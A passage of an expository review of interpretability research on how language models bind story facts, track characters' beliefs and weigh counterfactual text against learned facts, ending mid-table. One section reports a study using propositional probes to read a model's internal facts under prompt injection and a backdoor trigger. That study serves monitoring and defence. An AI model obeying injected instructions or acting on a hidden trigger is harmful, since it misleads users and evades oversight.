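In one task, Feng and Steinhardt found what they call direct binding, where the activations at a word contain the attribute itself, not just a tag shared with it. The prompt listed two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before showing a film review to classify. Feng and Steinhardt copied in activations from a prompt with the letters exchanged, but only those at the end of each option word and the space after it, where the two prompts had identical text. The answers almost always changed to match the other prompt, so the activations at the option word must have contained the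 letter itself. A model that bound the tower this way would have "Rome" in the activations at the tower's name, which is closer to the "written over" hypothesis.

### The tags record order

Several later experiments suggest that binding IDs reflect the order in which things appear, though they could in principle be arbitrary. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama-7B answers questions about seven boxes whose contents never change. They found a circuit, a small part of the model that accounts for most of its performance on a task, made up of 72 attention heads. When they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output, the model still answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the unmodified model. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero.

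The 72 heads form a relay in which the last group copies the object's name. Prakash and colleagues found that the earlier groups pass along the position of the box's clause among the others, rather than the name of the box or the object. They tested this with pairs of prompts that differed in only one of these respects at a time. Tang and colleagues later found much the same relay for objects that someone puts into a box partway through the text.

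Prakash and colleagues also tested versions of the model given extra training on arithmetic. These versions answered 82% of the box questions correctly. Using only the original 72 heads, they got 72% or 73% right. The extra training had mostly improved the existing method and added heads to it.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) called these labels ordering IDs. They are compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position hardly matters, provided the model computes a word's rank, as in "second box", while it processes the text and stores that rank in the word's activations. Changing the word's apparent position afterwards would then leave the stored rank unchanged.

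### Longer lists need more than order

Order works well for two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested models on prompts with 20 groups of linked words and found that they combine order, called the positional mechanism, with two other ways of retrieving an answer. The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer word.

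To tell these mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts for which each mechanism would produce a different answer. In the first prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model has to say what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the model has to say what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

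| Mechanism | What the copied activation carries | Predicted answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

The positional mechanism dominated when it pointed to the first or last groups in the list. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from Gemma-2-2b, the model studied most closely. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one it pointed to, so it tracked position only roughly. The other two mechanisms are more precise. Which of them matters more depends on whether the answer comes early or late in its group, because information in these models only flows forwards. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "tea" can contain "Tim", but not the reverse. The model therefore relies more on the reflexive pointer to answer "Who loves tea?"

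A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the word "pie" itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt to make its answer "cod", a word missing from the first. Copying the activation at the layer just before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, did. The earlier activation must have contained a pointer to "cod", which had no target in the first prompt.

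They combined the three mechanisms into a formula for the score of the answer in group i:

> score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + u(l) · 1{i = l} + v(r) · 1{i = r}

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups p, l and r respectively. The formula's first term is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ is greatest in the middle of the list. Each of the other terms adds a fixed amount to only one group. The weights w, u and v come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula scored 0.95 for Gemma-2-2b. Order alone scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.5 for treating every group as equally likely.

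The same pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. It suggests that when a story introduces many characters in a row, a model is most likely to give a neighbour's attribute to a character in the middle. Longer gaps between the introductions may make this worse. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

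### What each character knows

Characters in a story often have different information about the same events. If Teo moves the key out of the red box while Mara is away, she might still believe it is there. To follow the story, a model has to track both what is true in it and what each character believes.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote simple stories, called CausalToM, to study how models attach attributes to the right character or object. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers asked the model what Bob or Carla believes a container holds, and instructed it to answer "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen it filled. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered over 90% of the questions correctly, and they traced its computation only in cases it got right.

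The model answers using what they call lookbacks. In a lookback, the model copies the same piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside something the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token, where attention heads use it to find the matching address and fetch what is stored there. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the steps are:

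1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" carry order identifiers that mark them as the second character and the second object.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at "coffee" contain copies of both identifiers, which serve as an address. They also contain coffee's own identifier, which marks it as the second drink.
3. The question names Carla and the cup, and by layer 34 the model has copied their identifiers to the last token as pointers. Attention heads match them to the address at "coffee" and bring back the identifier for the second drink.
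4. That identifier becomes a new pointer. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads follow it to "coffee" and bring back the word itself.

The clearest evidence comes from a pair of stories with the correct answers "coffee" and "tea". Coffee is the second drink in its story, after beer, while tea is the first drink in the other. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as we'd expect if the activation already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". The model wouldn't give that answer for either story on its own, but we'd expect it if the activation contains only "the first drink", since beer is the first drink in the coffee story.

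The stories sometimes also state who can see whom. If Carla can see what Bob does, she knows that the bottle contains beer. Prakash and colleagues found that the model marks such a sentence with another identifier, which later tokens use to retrieve information about the person being watched. They copied the activations at that sentence from a story where Carla can see Bob into one where she can't. This changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Copying both worked from layer 10 onwards, as expected if the model has to match a pointer in one place with an address in the other. Prakash and colleagues think the model retrieves the watched character's order identifier, but this is less certain.

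In these stories, a model distinguishes what different characters know, but the characters' beliefs don't contradict each other. Each container is filled once, so a character is either right about its contents or has no belief about them. Contradictory beliefs appear only in a preliminary test on BigToM, an existing set of stories that includes characters with false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues paired stories in which a character had a true belief in one and a false belief in the other, then exchanged the activations at the sentence about what the character could see. Exchanging them in the early layers switched the model's answer to the other possible state. So the model can keep two incompatible versions of events available within one story and answer from either one, depending on whose belief the question is about.

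The method has limits. Not all of the experiments could be run on BigToM, and the model stored the information in different subspaces for the two sets of stories. On stories with three characters, the larger models Prakash and colleagues tried could answer when no character could see another, but none was consistently right when some characters could see others. Larger models have come out since, so this may no longer be true of the best ones. A novel is still much harder to follow than a CausalToM story, because its characters lie, change their minds and have beliefs about each other's beliefs.

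### Reading the facts back out

If bound words carry matching tags, a researcher should be able to use the tags to read a story's facts from the activations without asking the model anything. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) presents a method for doing this. In the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", ordinary probes first identify the names and occupations. The method then compares the words' activations within the binding subspace, where "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist". It turns each matching pair into a proposition, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

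Although trained only on simple English templates, the probes also worked when the same kinds of facts were rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. This suggests that they pick up something more general than the template's wording. But they need a fixed list of possible relations and attributes, so they couldn't read out everything in an open-ended story.

This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that models keep no running state, because the linked facts can include outdated ones, such as the key being in the red box.

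Feng and colleagues then tested three causes of answers that don't match the text: prompt injection, where an instruction hidden in the prompt diverts the model; a backdoor, which is a trigger built in during training that makes the model misbehave; and gender bias. In all three cases, the propositions they read from the activations still matched the text, so the model had represented the text correctly and the error arose later, when it produced an answer.

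If a model tested on a story answers that the tower is in Paris, its activations may still encode the story's location, Rome. The gender-bias result is the most relevant evidence because it involves an association from training that competes with the text. But an association between a gender and an occupation is looser than a fact about a landmark. The result also covers only cases where the model's answer follows the training association instead of the text. It doesn't show whether the learned fact would remain in the activations if the answer followed the text.

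### Would a tag leave the real tower intact?

The formula for binding vectors makes a simple prediction about the tower:

> activation at "Eiffel Tower" = fₑ(tower) + bₑ(0)
>
> activation at "Rome" = fₐ(Rome) + bₐ(0)

The first line contains nothing about Rome except a tag that would be the same for any other city. If fₑ(tower) includes what the model learned about the tower, such as its location in Paris, binding does not change that information. The story fact would be stored separately from the learned one, and the model would need only the tags to find it.

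Some of the experiments support part of this picture, because they combine facts from the prompt with learned facts. The model needs both to answer "Paris" when Alice lives in the capital of France. In a harder version, Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, the person living in Paris likes tan, and the model has to say which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65b was right 73% to 79% of the time. Swapping either the names' tags or the countries' tags reduced this to about 25%, and swapping both brought it back to 71% to 77%. France evidently keeps its learned capital when the model links it to a character. Similarly, a model that linked the tower to Rome could then infer that the tower is in Italy.

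In these cases the learned fact helps the model answer. None of the binding experiments used an entity for which the model had already learned an attribute of the kind the text gave it. The model has no prior knowledge of where Alice lives, what Box F contains or what Carla put in her cup. The formula may still hold for the tower, but the experiments haven't tested it where fₑ(tower) already favours a different city.

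The research on pointers also doesn't explain why the model would choose "Rome" over "Paris", though binding can explain how "Rome" becomes available as an answer. In BigToM, both versions of events are in the text, so a pointer can lead to either of them. The story of the tower contains "Rome" but not "Paris", and the test with "cod" showed that a pointer to a missing word finds nothing. The model would have to get "Paris" from its weights in some other way.

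The model could also use direct binding, in which attention heads copy "Rome" into the activations at later mentions of the tower's name. In the multiple-choice task, models sometimes store an attribute at the entity itself, but it's unclear whether they would do so for a famous landmark.

An experimenter could test this with a story that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome and Big Ben in Madrid. If swapping the cities' tags made the model place the tower in Madrid and Big Ben in Rome, that would show that tags also control facts that contradict reality. The experimenter could then erase the difference between the tags. With invented characters, this leaves the model guessing between the attributes in the prompt. With landmarks, it might instead answer "Paris" and "London", which would mean it could still retrieve the learned locations while reading a story that contradicted them.

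## When a story contradicts a learned fact, which one does the model use?

People quickly accept what a story tells them, even when it is impossible. In *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) measured how quickly by recording the brain activity of Dutch students listening to short stories. They looked at the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger when the word is harder to relate to its context.

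In one story, a psychotherapist sees a patient with emotional problems, who is a sailor in one version and a yacht in the other. In the first sentence, "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor". By the third sentence, the two words no longer differed significantly, although the verb before them ("consoled") still produced a slightly larger response in the yacht version. That difference had also disappeared by the fifth sentence, so listeners adjusted to a talking yacht within a few sentences.

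In the other experiment, the stories directly contradicted what listeners knew. The 42 participants heard stories such as one about a peanut who dances and sings about a girl he has just met. Towards the end, the narrator describes the peanut as either "in love" or "salted". Outside the story, "salted" is a much more natural description of a peanut, but here it produced a larger N400 than "in love". Nieuwland and Van Berkum concluded that listeners can temporarily "bracket" their knowledge of what living and non-living things can do.

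In *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) gave the same 60 stories to six Dutch language models. They measured surprisal, which is higher when a model gives a word a lower probability. When the prompt contained only the final sentence, all six models showed lower surprisal for endings like "salted". When it contained the whole story, this advantage disappeared in every model and reversed in two, as it had for the human listeners.

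They then tried a much simpler method than a language model, using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect which other words a word tends to appear with. They averaged the vectors of all the words before the ending and measured how close the average was to each ending. This method ignores word order and doesn't represent who did what. Yet with two of the three sets of vectors they tried, it also favoured "in love" over "salted", because words such as "dancing", "smile" and "crazy" were enough to bring the average closer to "in love".

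The peanut effect can therefore arise without any representation of the peanut as a living thing. People may well form one, but this experiment can't establish that they or language models do. The same caution applies to the tower. If a story mentions the Colosseum, the Tiber and carbonara, "Rome" becomes a more likely word whatever the sentence is about. A convincing test needs a question for which these associations make the wrong answer more likely.

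### Early tests with "if" and "might"

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, built such a test from sentences like "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them." The next sentence is about what families would feed their cats, and the researchers compared the probabilities that five models assigned to "cabbages" and "fish". In another version, the text states that cats are carnivores, so "fish" is right. A further version keeps the vegetarian premise but begins the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" right again, although the word "vegetarians" is still a cue for "cabbages". The table shows how often each model assigned the higher probability to answers like "cabbages" in a large set of automatically generated items.

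| Model | "If cats were vegetarians" (should be high) | "Because cats are carnivores" (should be low) | "If cats were vegetarians", then "In reality" (should be low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 2.5% | 28.0% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 15.6% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 26.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 29.5% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 14.3% | 39.4% |

Every model preferred "cabbages" more often after the vegetarian premise than after the true statement. For four of the five models, adding "In reality" changed the preference by less than ten percentage points, which suggests they were mostly responding to the word "vegetarians". Only GPT-3 distinguished much between the hypothetical world and the real one, but on a smaller set from a psychology experiment its preference fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

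GPT-3 also had the strongest knowledge of the real world. With no premise, it preferred the unrealistic answer in only 14.7% of the generated items, the lowest share of the five models. Li, Yu and Ettinger then compared individual items and reported that, in all five models, stronger knowledge of a fact went with a stronger preference for the counterfactual answer when the premise called for it. This is surprising if the learned fact and the premise simply compete, because a stronger learned fact should then be harder to override. The researchers suggest that a fact that appears often in training may also appear often in hypothetical statements, which would give the model more examples of how to set it aside. They didn't test this explanation, and they note that world knowledge needs a more careful measure than theirs.

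Understanding a hypothetical statement also means not mistaking it for a fact. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, tested this with 50 simple questions, each paired with a sentence that answered it. They wrote a true version of each sentence, one that contradicted a learned fact, and one about something imaginary, such as a people called the Zogloxians who fought for women's rights.

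When the sentence was a plain statement, LLaMA 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 (with one of its two prompts) did about as well when it contradicted a real-world fact as when it was true. GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 with its other prompt, scored below 70%. In 93% of the errors on plain statements, the model declined to answer, and in only 7% it gave the real-world answer.

Basmov and colleagues then changed the sentences so that they no longer answered the question. If the text says the Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights, it doesn't establish what they fought for, and the model should say so. All the models did far worse on sentences with "might", "could" or "if" than on plain statements. On the imaginary versions, about 95% of GPT-3.5's errors came from treating the altered sentence as a plain statement. Models that had followed the text on plain statements also began to rely on learned facts again,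 and were more likely to accept a hypothetical claim as an answer when it was true in reality.

Stories consist largely of plain statements, which these models handle well, but characters also speculate. If Mara says the tower might have stood in Madrid, it still stands in Rome, and a model that overlooks "might" will get its location wrong. The models in both studies are several generations old, so their scores matter less than the kinds of sentence that caused errors.

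### The wording can decide the answer

A more recent study, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), covers many more models but uses blunter contradictions. The researchers tested 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families, with up to 32 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, they state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. They counted how often each model gave the answer in the text (London) and how often the learned one (Warsaw). Their main set covers 218 countries, and smaller sets cover facts such as who wrote a book or what sport an athlete plays.

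They also replaced the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the same claim. This comparison is more relevant to fiction because a single sentence is hardly a story. The longer text raised the share of answers that followed it in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points and a range of 1 to 57. In the Pythia models, stating the false fact twice instead of once also raised the share that followed the text, to between 85% and 97%.

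The fluent passage might work by making the false claim more coherent, or just by adding text. To test this, Fouilhé and colleagues went back to the single sentence and put an unrelated passage about plant cells between it and the question. For Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of this passage raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. The effect was inconsistent in other model families, and in one Ministral model the share fell by nearly 39 percentage points. Only the fluent passage raised the share in every model tested, so coherence probably matters, but in some models part of the increase may have little to do with what the passage says.

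True facts elsewhere in the prompt can make a model less likely to follow a false one. Pythia models of almost every size followed the false statement less often as more true capitals of other countries were added to the prompt. The same might happen with a story that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome but leaves Big Ben in London and the Kremlin in Moscow, although the study didn't test stories of this kind.

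The form of the question had the largest effect. When the prompt asked Qwen3-14B for a country's capital in the usual question-and-answer form, the model never preferred the learned answer. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same phrase for another country, it preferred the learned answer 95% of the time. One plausible reason is that "of course" usually introduces common knowledge, which makes the real capital a more likely next word. Fouilhé and colleagues don't claim to know which features of the wording matter. But the switch shows that the model has both answers available, so testing it with only one form of question would have been misleading.

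Larger models gave the learned answer more often, partly because small models had learned fewer of the facts. Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or fewer could not name who wrote the books in the set even without a contradiction, so when they repeated a false text's answer, it did not conflict with a learned one. Extra training after the main phase had no consistent effect. The instruction-following Ministral models gave the learned answer about 21 points more often than the base versions, while Qwen3 gave it about 13 points less often after further training.

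Seventeen of the 31 models also gave the learned capital more often for countries whose names are more common in ordinary text, though in the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation was close to zero. The result in those 17 models seems to conflict with the earlier finding that stronger knowledge makes models better at following a counterfactual, but the two studies presented the contradiction differently. "If cats were vegetarians" is clearly hypothetical, while "The capital of Poland is London" looks like a mistake. Strong knowledge might help a model both follow a stated hypothetical and reject an apparent error. If so, models should follow a false statement more often in a story that is clearly fiction than when the same statement appears with no explanation.

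These experiments limited each answer to ten tokens and didn't use the chat format that many of the models had been trained on. Models that normally reason at length before answering couldn't do so. The results therefore show a model's immediate answer, which may differ from the one it would give if it could reason first.

### When a model corrects the text

A model can also change a detail that contradicts reality when nobody has asked about it. In *Harmful Factuality* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced names in 1,000 passages based on Wikipedia with wrong ones, then asked models to summarize the passages, rephrase them or answer questions about them. If a passage describes Confucius as an American philosopher and the summary describes him as Chinese, the summary is true but misrepresents its source.

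In the summaries, GPT-4o restored the original name in just over 5% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini about half as often. Llama-3.1-8B did so about twice as often as a model with 1 billion parameters, so here too the larger models relied more on what they had learned. These percentages count every altered name, including those the summary left out, so the models restored a larger share of the names they mentioned.

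GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the altered names in the first quarter of a passage, 2.4% of those in the middle half and 1.0% of those in the last quarter. Wikipedia articles tend to open with their most important facts, so this difference may reflect importance as much as position. Names central to a passage's subject were restored at the highest rate of all. Under either explanation, a model would be more likely to restore the real fact in the story of Mara's key, which puts its contrary fact in the first sentence and makes a famous landmark the subject.

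The prompts in this study did not indicate that the passages were fiction. A user who submits an essay about Confucius may welcome a correction, but a novelist who asks for a chapter summary would not. Li, Zhang and colleagues roughly halved the rate of corrections by telling the models to use only the information in the text. That instruction would be too strict for a story, because readers need most of what they know about the real world to understand one. A better instruction would tell the model to follow the story where it conflicts with learned facts and to rely on those facts everywhere else.

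### Mistakes that don't come from a conflict

A wrong answer about an unreal world is not always caused by a learned fact. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) removed the conflict between the two for comparison. They turned the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, into templates. From each template they generated ten fictitious documents with invented people, places, dates and quantities. Rules kept the logic the same, so the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the total and events stayed in order. Each document came with 12 questions, for a total of 1,200 about the real documents and 12,000 about the fictitious ones.

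All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several others from 2025 and 2026, did worse on the fictitious documents when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop was 15.7%, and drops were larger for questions that required inference than for those that required arithmetic. But when the models were wrong, they rarely gave the answer that was correct in the original article.

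These are invented facts, like the location of Mara's key, and the learned fact was unlikely to interfere because the document didn't name the real people or places. The models simply reasoned less well about unfamiliar things. Experimenters who test contrary facts should therefore also test invented ones, as Basmov and colleagues did with the Zogloxians. If a model makes as many errors about an imaginary tower in an imaginary city as it does about the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the learned location of the real tower isn't the main cause.

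Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NEOQA*, went further and generated sequences of fictional news events in which common sense and physical laws still hold but every named person and organisation is invented. They also removed articles that a question depended on, so that the right response was to say the question couldn't be answered. The models often answered anyway, and they missed small mismatches between the question and the articles. They couldn't have remembered these events from training, so they must have been guessing from what the remaining text made plausible. A wrong answer about a story can come from the same sort of guess rather than from a learned fact.

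### From repeating a fact to reasoning with it

A model can pass most of the tests with capital cities by repeating a word from the prompt. If it is told that the tower is in Rome and then asked which city the tower is in, it can copy "Rome". Working out what else has to change if the tower is in Rome would show more understanding.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, illustrate this by asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to use one learned fact, that the tower is in Paris, and override another, that Paris is in France. This is harder than answering which language people would speak in Paris if it were in Spain, because the model has to remember where the tower is before it can tell that the premise matters.

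A model can fail in two ways. It can ignore the story's premise and answer "France", or it can apply the premise to a question the premise doesn't affect. For example, if New York were in Canada, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France, so a model that placed the tower in Canada would be over-applying the premise.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with yes-or-no questions about causes, each with a premise. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Both models did well when the premise repeated something they already knew or was irrelevant. When it added something new, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. For example, one premise said that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the models had to decide whether rain improves his health. When the premise contradicted a learned fact, accuracy fell to near 50%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't solve the problem,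 and further training on 160 worked examples helped only slightly with the contradictions.

The near-chance scores probably overstate the difficulty, because some of the questions are hard to judge. In one, the premise is that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. The intended answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But someone could reasonably object that too much water still harms a cactus, since the premise doesn't say otherwise. Lewis's principle of keeping as much of reality as the premise allows doesn't easily settle the answer. Models also had trouble with the questions about Timmy, which don't directly contradict anything, so strange premises in general may cause part of the difficulty.

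The results show that a model can have all the facts it needs and still combine them badly. It is uncertain how well the newest models do, because GPT-5 came out in 2025 and the 2026 study of capitals used only models small enough for the researchers to run themselves.

### Which country is the tower in?

In the story of Mara's key, the tower is in Rome and Rome is still in Italy, so the tower is in Italy. The tower would also be in Italy if all of Paris were moved there, as in the question about Paris, but then the Louvre would be in Italy too. In Mara's story, the Louvre stays in France because only the tower moves.

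A correct answer of "Italy" is weak evidence by itself, because "Rome" is in the prompt and is strongly associated with Italy. A model might give the same answer for any landmark, much as the word vectors gave a higher score to a peanut in love. The table therefore includes questions whose answers should stay the same. Its last two columns show what a model would probably answer if it made one of the two mistakes.

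| Question | Correct answer | If the model ignores the premise | If the model over-applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the story, which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | France | Italy |
| In the story, which river runs through the tower's city? | The Tiber | The Seine | The Tiber |
| In the story, which country is the Louvre in? | France | France | Italy |
| In the story, what is the capital of France? | Paris | Paris | Rome |
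| In reality, which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France | France | Italy |

Questions about the fictional tower can show only whether a model ignores the premise, while those about the Louvre, the French capital and the real tower can show only whether it over-applies the premise. A model with one of these faults would get full marks on a test that checked only for the other. A model that always answered from real-world facts would get three of the five questions right, and so would one that answered only from the story's geography, if it happened to get one of the unchanged facts right.

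The tower's material and height stay as they are in reality, but distances from it change. If Mara walks from the tower to the Colosseum in an afternoon, the model should accept this, although nobody could do it from the real tower.

The question about the real tower is most like the "In reality" sentences about cats. In 28% of those sentences, GPT-3 preferred the answer that fitted the hypothetical world, which is the same mistake as putting the real tower in Italy. A model that answers "Italy" for the story and "France" for reality can still use the learned fact while the story is in its prompt. Its answers alone don't show whether "France" was also a competing candidate in the model when it answered "Italy".

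## Does the learned fact survive inside the model while the story fact wins?

To find out whether "Paris" is still present when a model answers "Rome", researchers have to look at its activations. Since 2023, several groups have done this with a false statement followed by a sentence or question about the same fact. For the tower, the prompt might be:

> The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in the city of

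### One prompt, layer by layer

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with prompts such as one that names Rome as the capital of France and then asks for France's capital. They blocked the last token from attending to one part of the prompt, over a few layers at a time. If the probability of the model's answer changed, the model was using that part at those layers.

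In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 facts that GPT-2 small completes correctly without added context, such as that Apple developed the iPhone, and put a false version before each one. They then used the logit lens to see which next tokens scored highest at an early layer. The logit lens converts the residual stream at that layer into next-token scores, which the model normally does only after its last layer.

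Applied to the tower, the two studies suggest this sequence:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add learned information at the words "Eiffel Tower", including the city. In GPT-2 small, the first of these blocks raised the true answer's average score at the subject from 0.9 to 1.93 in the sentence to be completed. The false answer scores highest at the word "Rome" itself.
2. In the early and middle layers, attention heads bring the question to the last token. They bring the relation ("is in the city of") before the subject ("Eiffel Tower").
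3. In the later layers, heads at the last token collect "Rome" from the word in the text and "Paris" from the mentions of the tower. GPT-2 XL does most of this in the second half of its 48 layers.
4. The scores of both cities rise from layer to layer. In GPT-2 small, a gap in favour of the text's answer opens after the fifth of its 12 layers and then widens.

When GPT-2 XL gave the learned answer, it relied partly on the subject's name inside the false sentence. Blocking attention to that name made the learned answer less likely, while blocking attention to the false capital made the learned answer more likely. The name comes before the false capital, so the contradiction can't have overwritten the learned answer at the name.

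By the last layer of GPT-2 small, the learned answer and the story's answer both had average scores of around 15. The learned answer's high score is weaker evidence of recall than it looks, because the words "is in the city of" raise the score of every city, including Madrid. The score for Paris is evidence of recall only to the extent that it exceeds the scores of cities unconnected with the tower. Ortu and colleagues also warn that the logit lens can be misleading, especially in early layers.

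### Turning single heads up and down

If the model collects both answers, changing the heads that collect them should change which one it gives. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested this in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, using Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 attention heads. They paired every country with every wrong capital to make 62,992 prompts, such as one that gives London as the capital of Poland. For each head, they measured how much its output favoured the learned capital over the one in the prompt. They picked a memory head, which favoured the learned capital, and an in-context head, which favoured the capital in the prompt.

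Yu and colleagues then multiplied each head's output by a fixed number. Without this change, the model gave the text's capital 26% of the time and the learned one 43% of the time. When they multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, the figures became 86.2% and 4%. The negative number reversed the head's contribution, so the head now made "Warsaw" less likely.

Before this change, the model gave the learned capital more often for countries that were common in its training data. That pattern disappeared afterwards, which suggests that this head was an important route by which well-known facts reached the answer.

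Bringing back the learned capital was harder. Turning up the memory head raised the share of learned answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because other research links learned facts to the feed-forward blocks. The memory head also seems to be specialized for places rather than learned facts in general. The words it promoted were largely geographical, and when Yu and colleagues applied the same change to facts about other subjects, such as who made a product, the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more that fitted neither.

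In GPT-2 small, Ortu and colleagues found heads that favour the true answer indirectly, by lowering the score of the text's answer. The text's answer still scored higher than the learned one in 96% of prompts. Two heads, in the last two layers, made up about 70% of all the heads' opposition to it. They attend to "Rome" and lower its score, rather than retrieving "Paris" from "Eiffel Tower", and they give "Paris" less support than the average for their layers. Earlier research found that the same two heads suppress copying in general. They can therefore make the model's answers more accurate without carrying any information about what is true, and they would presumably also work against an invented fact such as the key's blue box.

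Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention from the last token to the false answer by five. The learned answer then ranked above the text's answer in 50% of prompts, up from 4%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the figure from 30% to 50%. Ortu and colleagues call this contest between recalling and copying a competition of mechanisms.

These heads mainly lower the score for "Rome", which bears on whether the learned fact survives. If an intervention brings out "Paris" without supplying it, the score for "Paris" must come from somewhere else in the model. However, the researchers compared only these two answers, so "Paris" could overtake a weakened "Rome" while some other word scored higher than both.

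The learned answer also won more often when the two answers were similar in meaning. In Pythia-6.9B, it won in almost 45% of prompts with the most similar pairs. Paris and Rome are both large European capitals, so the tower example may be a fairly hard case for a model meant to follow the story.

### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues estimated how much each of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL contributed to the learned answer and to the text's answer. They took the top 5% for the learned answer as "memory heads" and the top 5% for the text's answer as "context heads". The memory heads mostly retrieved learned answers, and the context heads mostly retrieved answers from the text. They concluded that the conflict arises in the later layers, where the last token receives both answers.

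They tested this by pruning heads (setting their output to zero). They chose which heads to prune by replacing each head's output, one at a time, with its output from a prompt with the capital blanked out. Across eight models, pruning heads that worked against the learned capital raised the share of learned answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning heads that worked against the text's capital raised the share of text-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

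These shares are of all answers, including those that matched neither capital. The learned capital was therefore the model's actual answer, not just the stronger of two candidates, so this is firmer evidence than the experiment with GPT-2 small.

Instructions worked much less reliably. When Jin and colleagues told GPT-2 XL to answer from memory, the share of answers giving the learned capital fell from 59.2% to 12.5%. Pruning the heads they had chosen using capitals also affected other kinds of facts, but more in some models than in others. For facts about continents, it raised the share of learned answers from 30.9% to 90.5% in LLaMA2-7B, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% in GPT-2 XL.

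They also gave GPT-2 XL a true and a false statement of the same fact. It chose the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the text instead of recalling it from the subject. Likewise, if Teo remarks in a story that the tower used to be in Paris, a model that later says "Paris" may only be repeating Teo, so a test of whether the learned fact survives should keep the word "Paris" out of the story.

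### Heads that carry both signals

The division into memory heads and context heads depended on the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared prompts with no contradiction, a one-line contradiction, and a coherent paragraph arguing for the false claim. The paragraph is the closest of the three to a story.

Researchers removed parts of a Gemma model and measured how this changed the probability of its learned answers about capitals. Removing almost any part made the learned answer less likely when nothing contradicted it, and more likely when a paragraph contradicted it. When a single line contradicted it, some removals raised the answer's probability and others lowered it.

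Individual heads changed too. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the text's answer after a one-line contradiction, which suggests that all four had been lowering it.

| Head | Effect of removal on the text's answer, one line | Effect of removal on the text's answer, paragraph |
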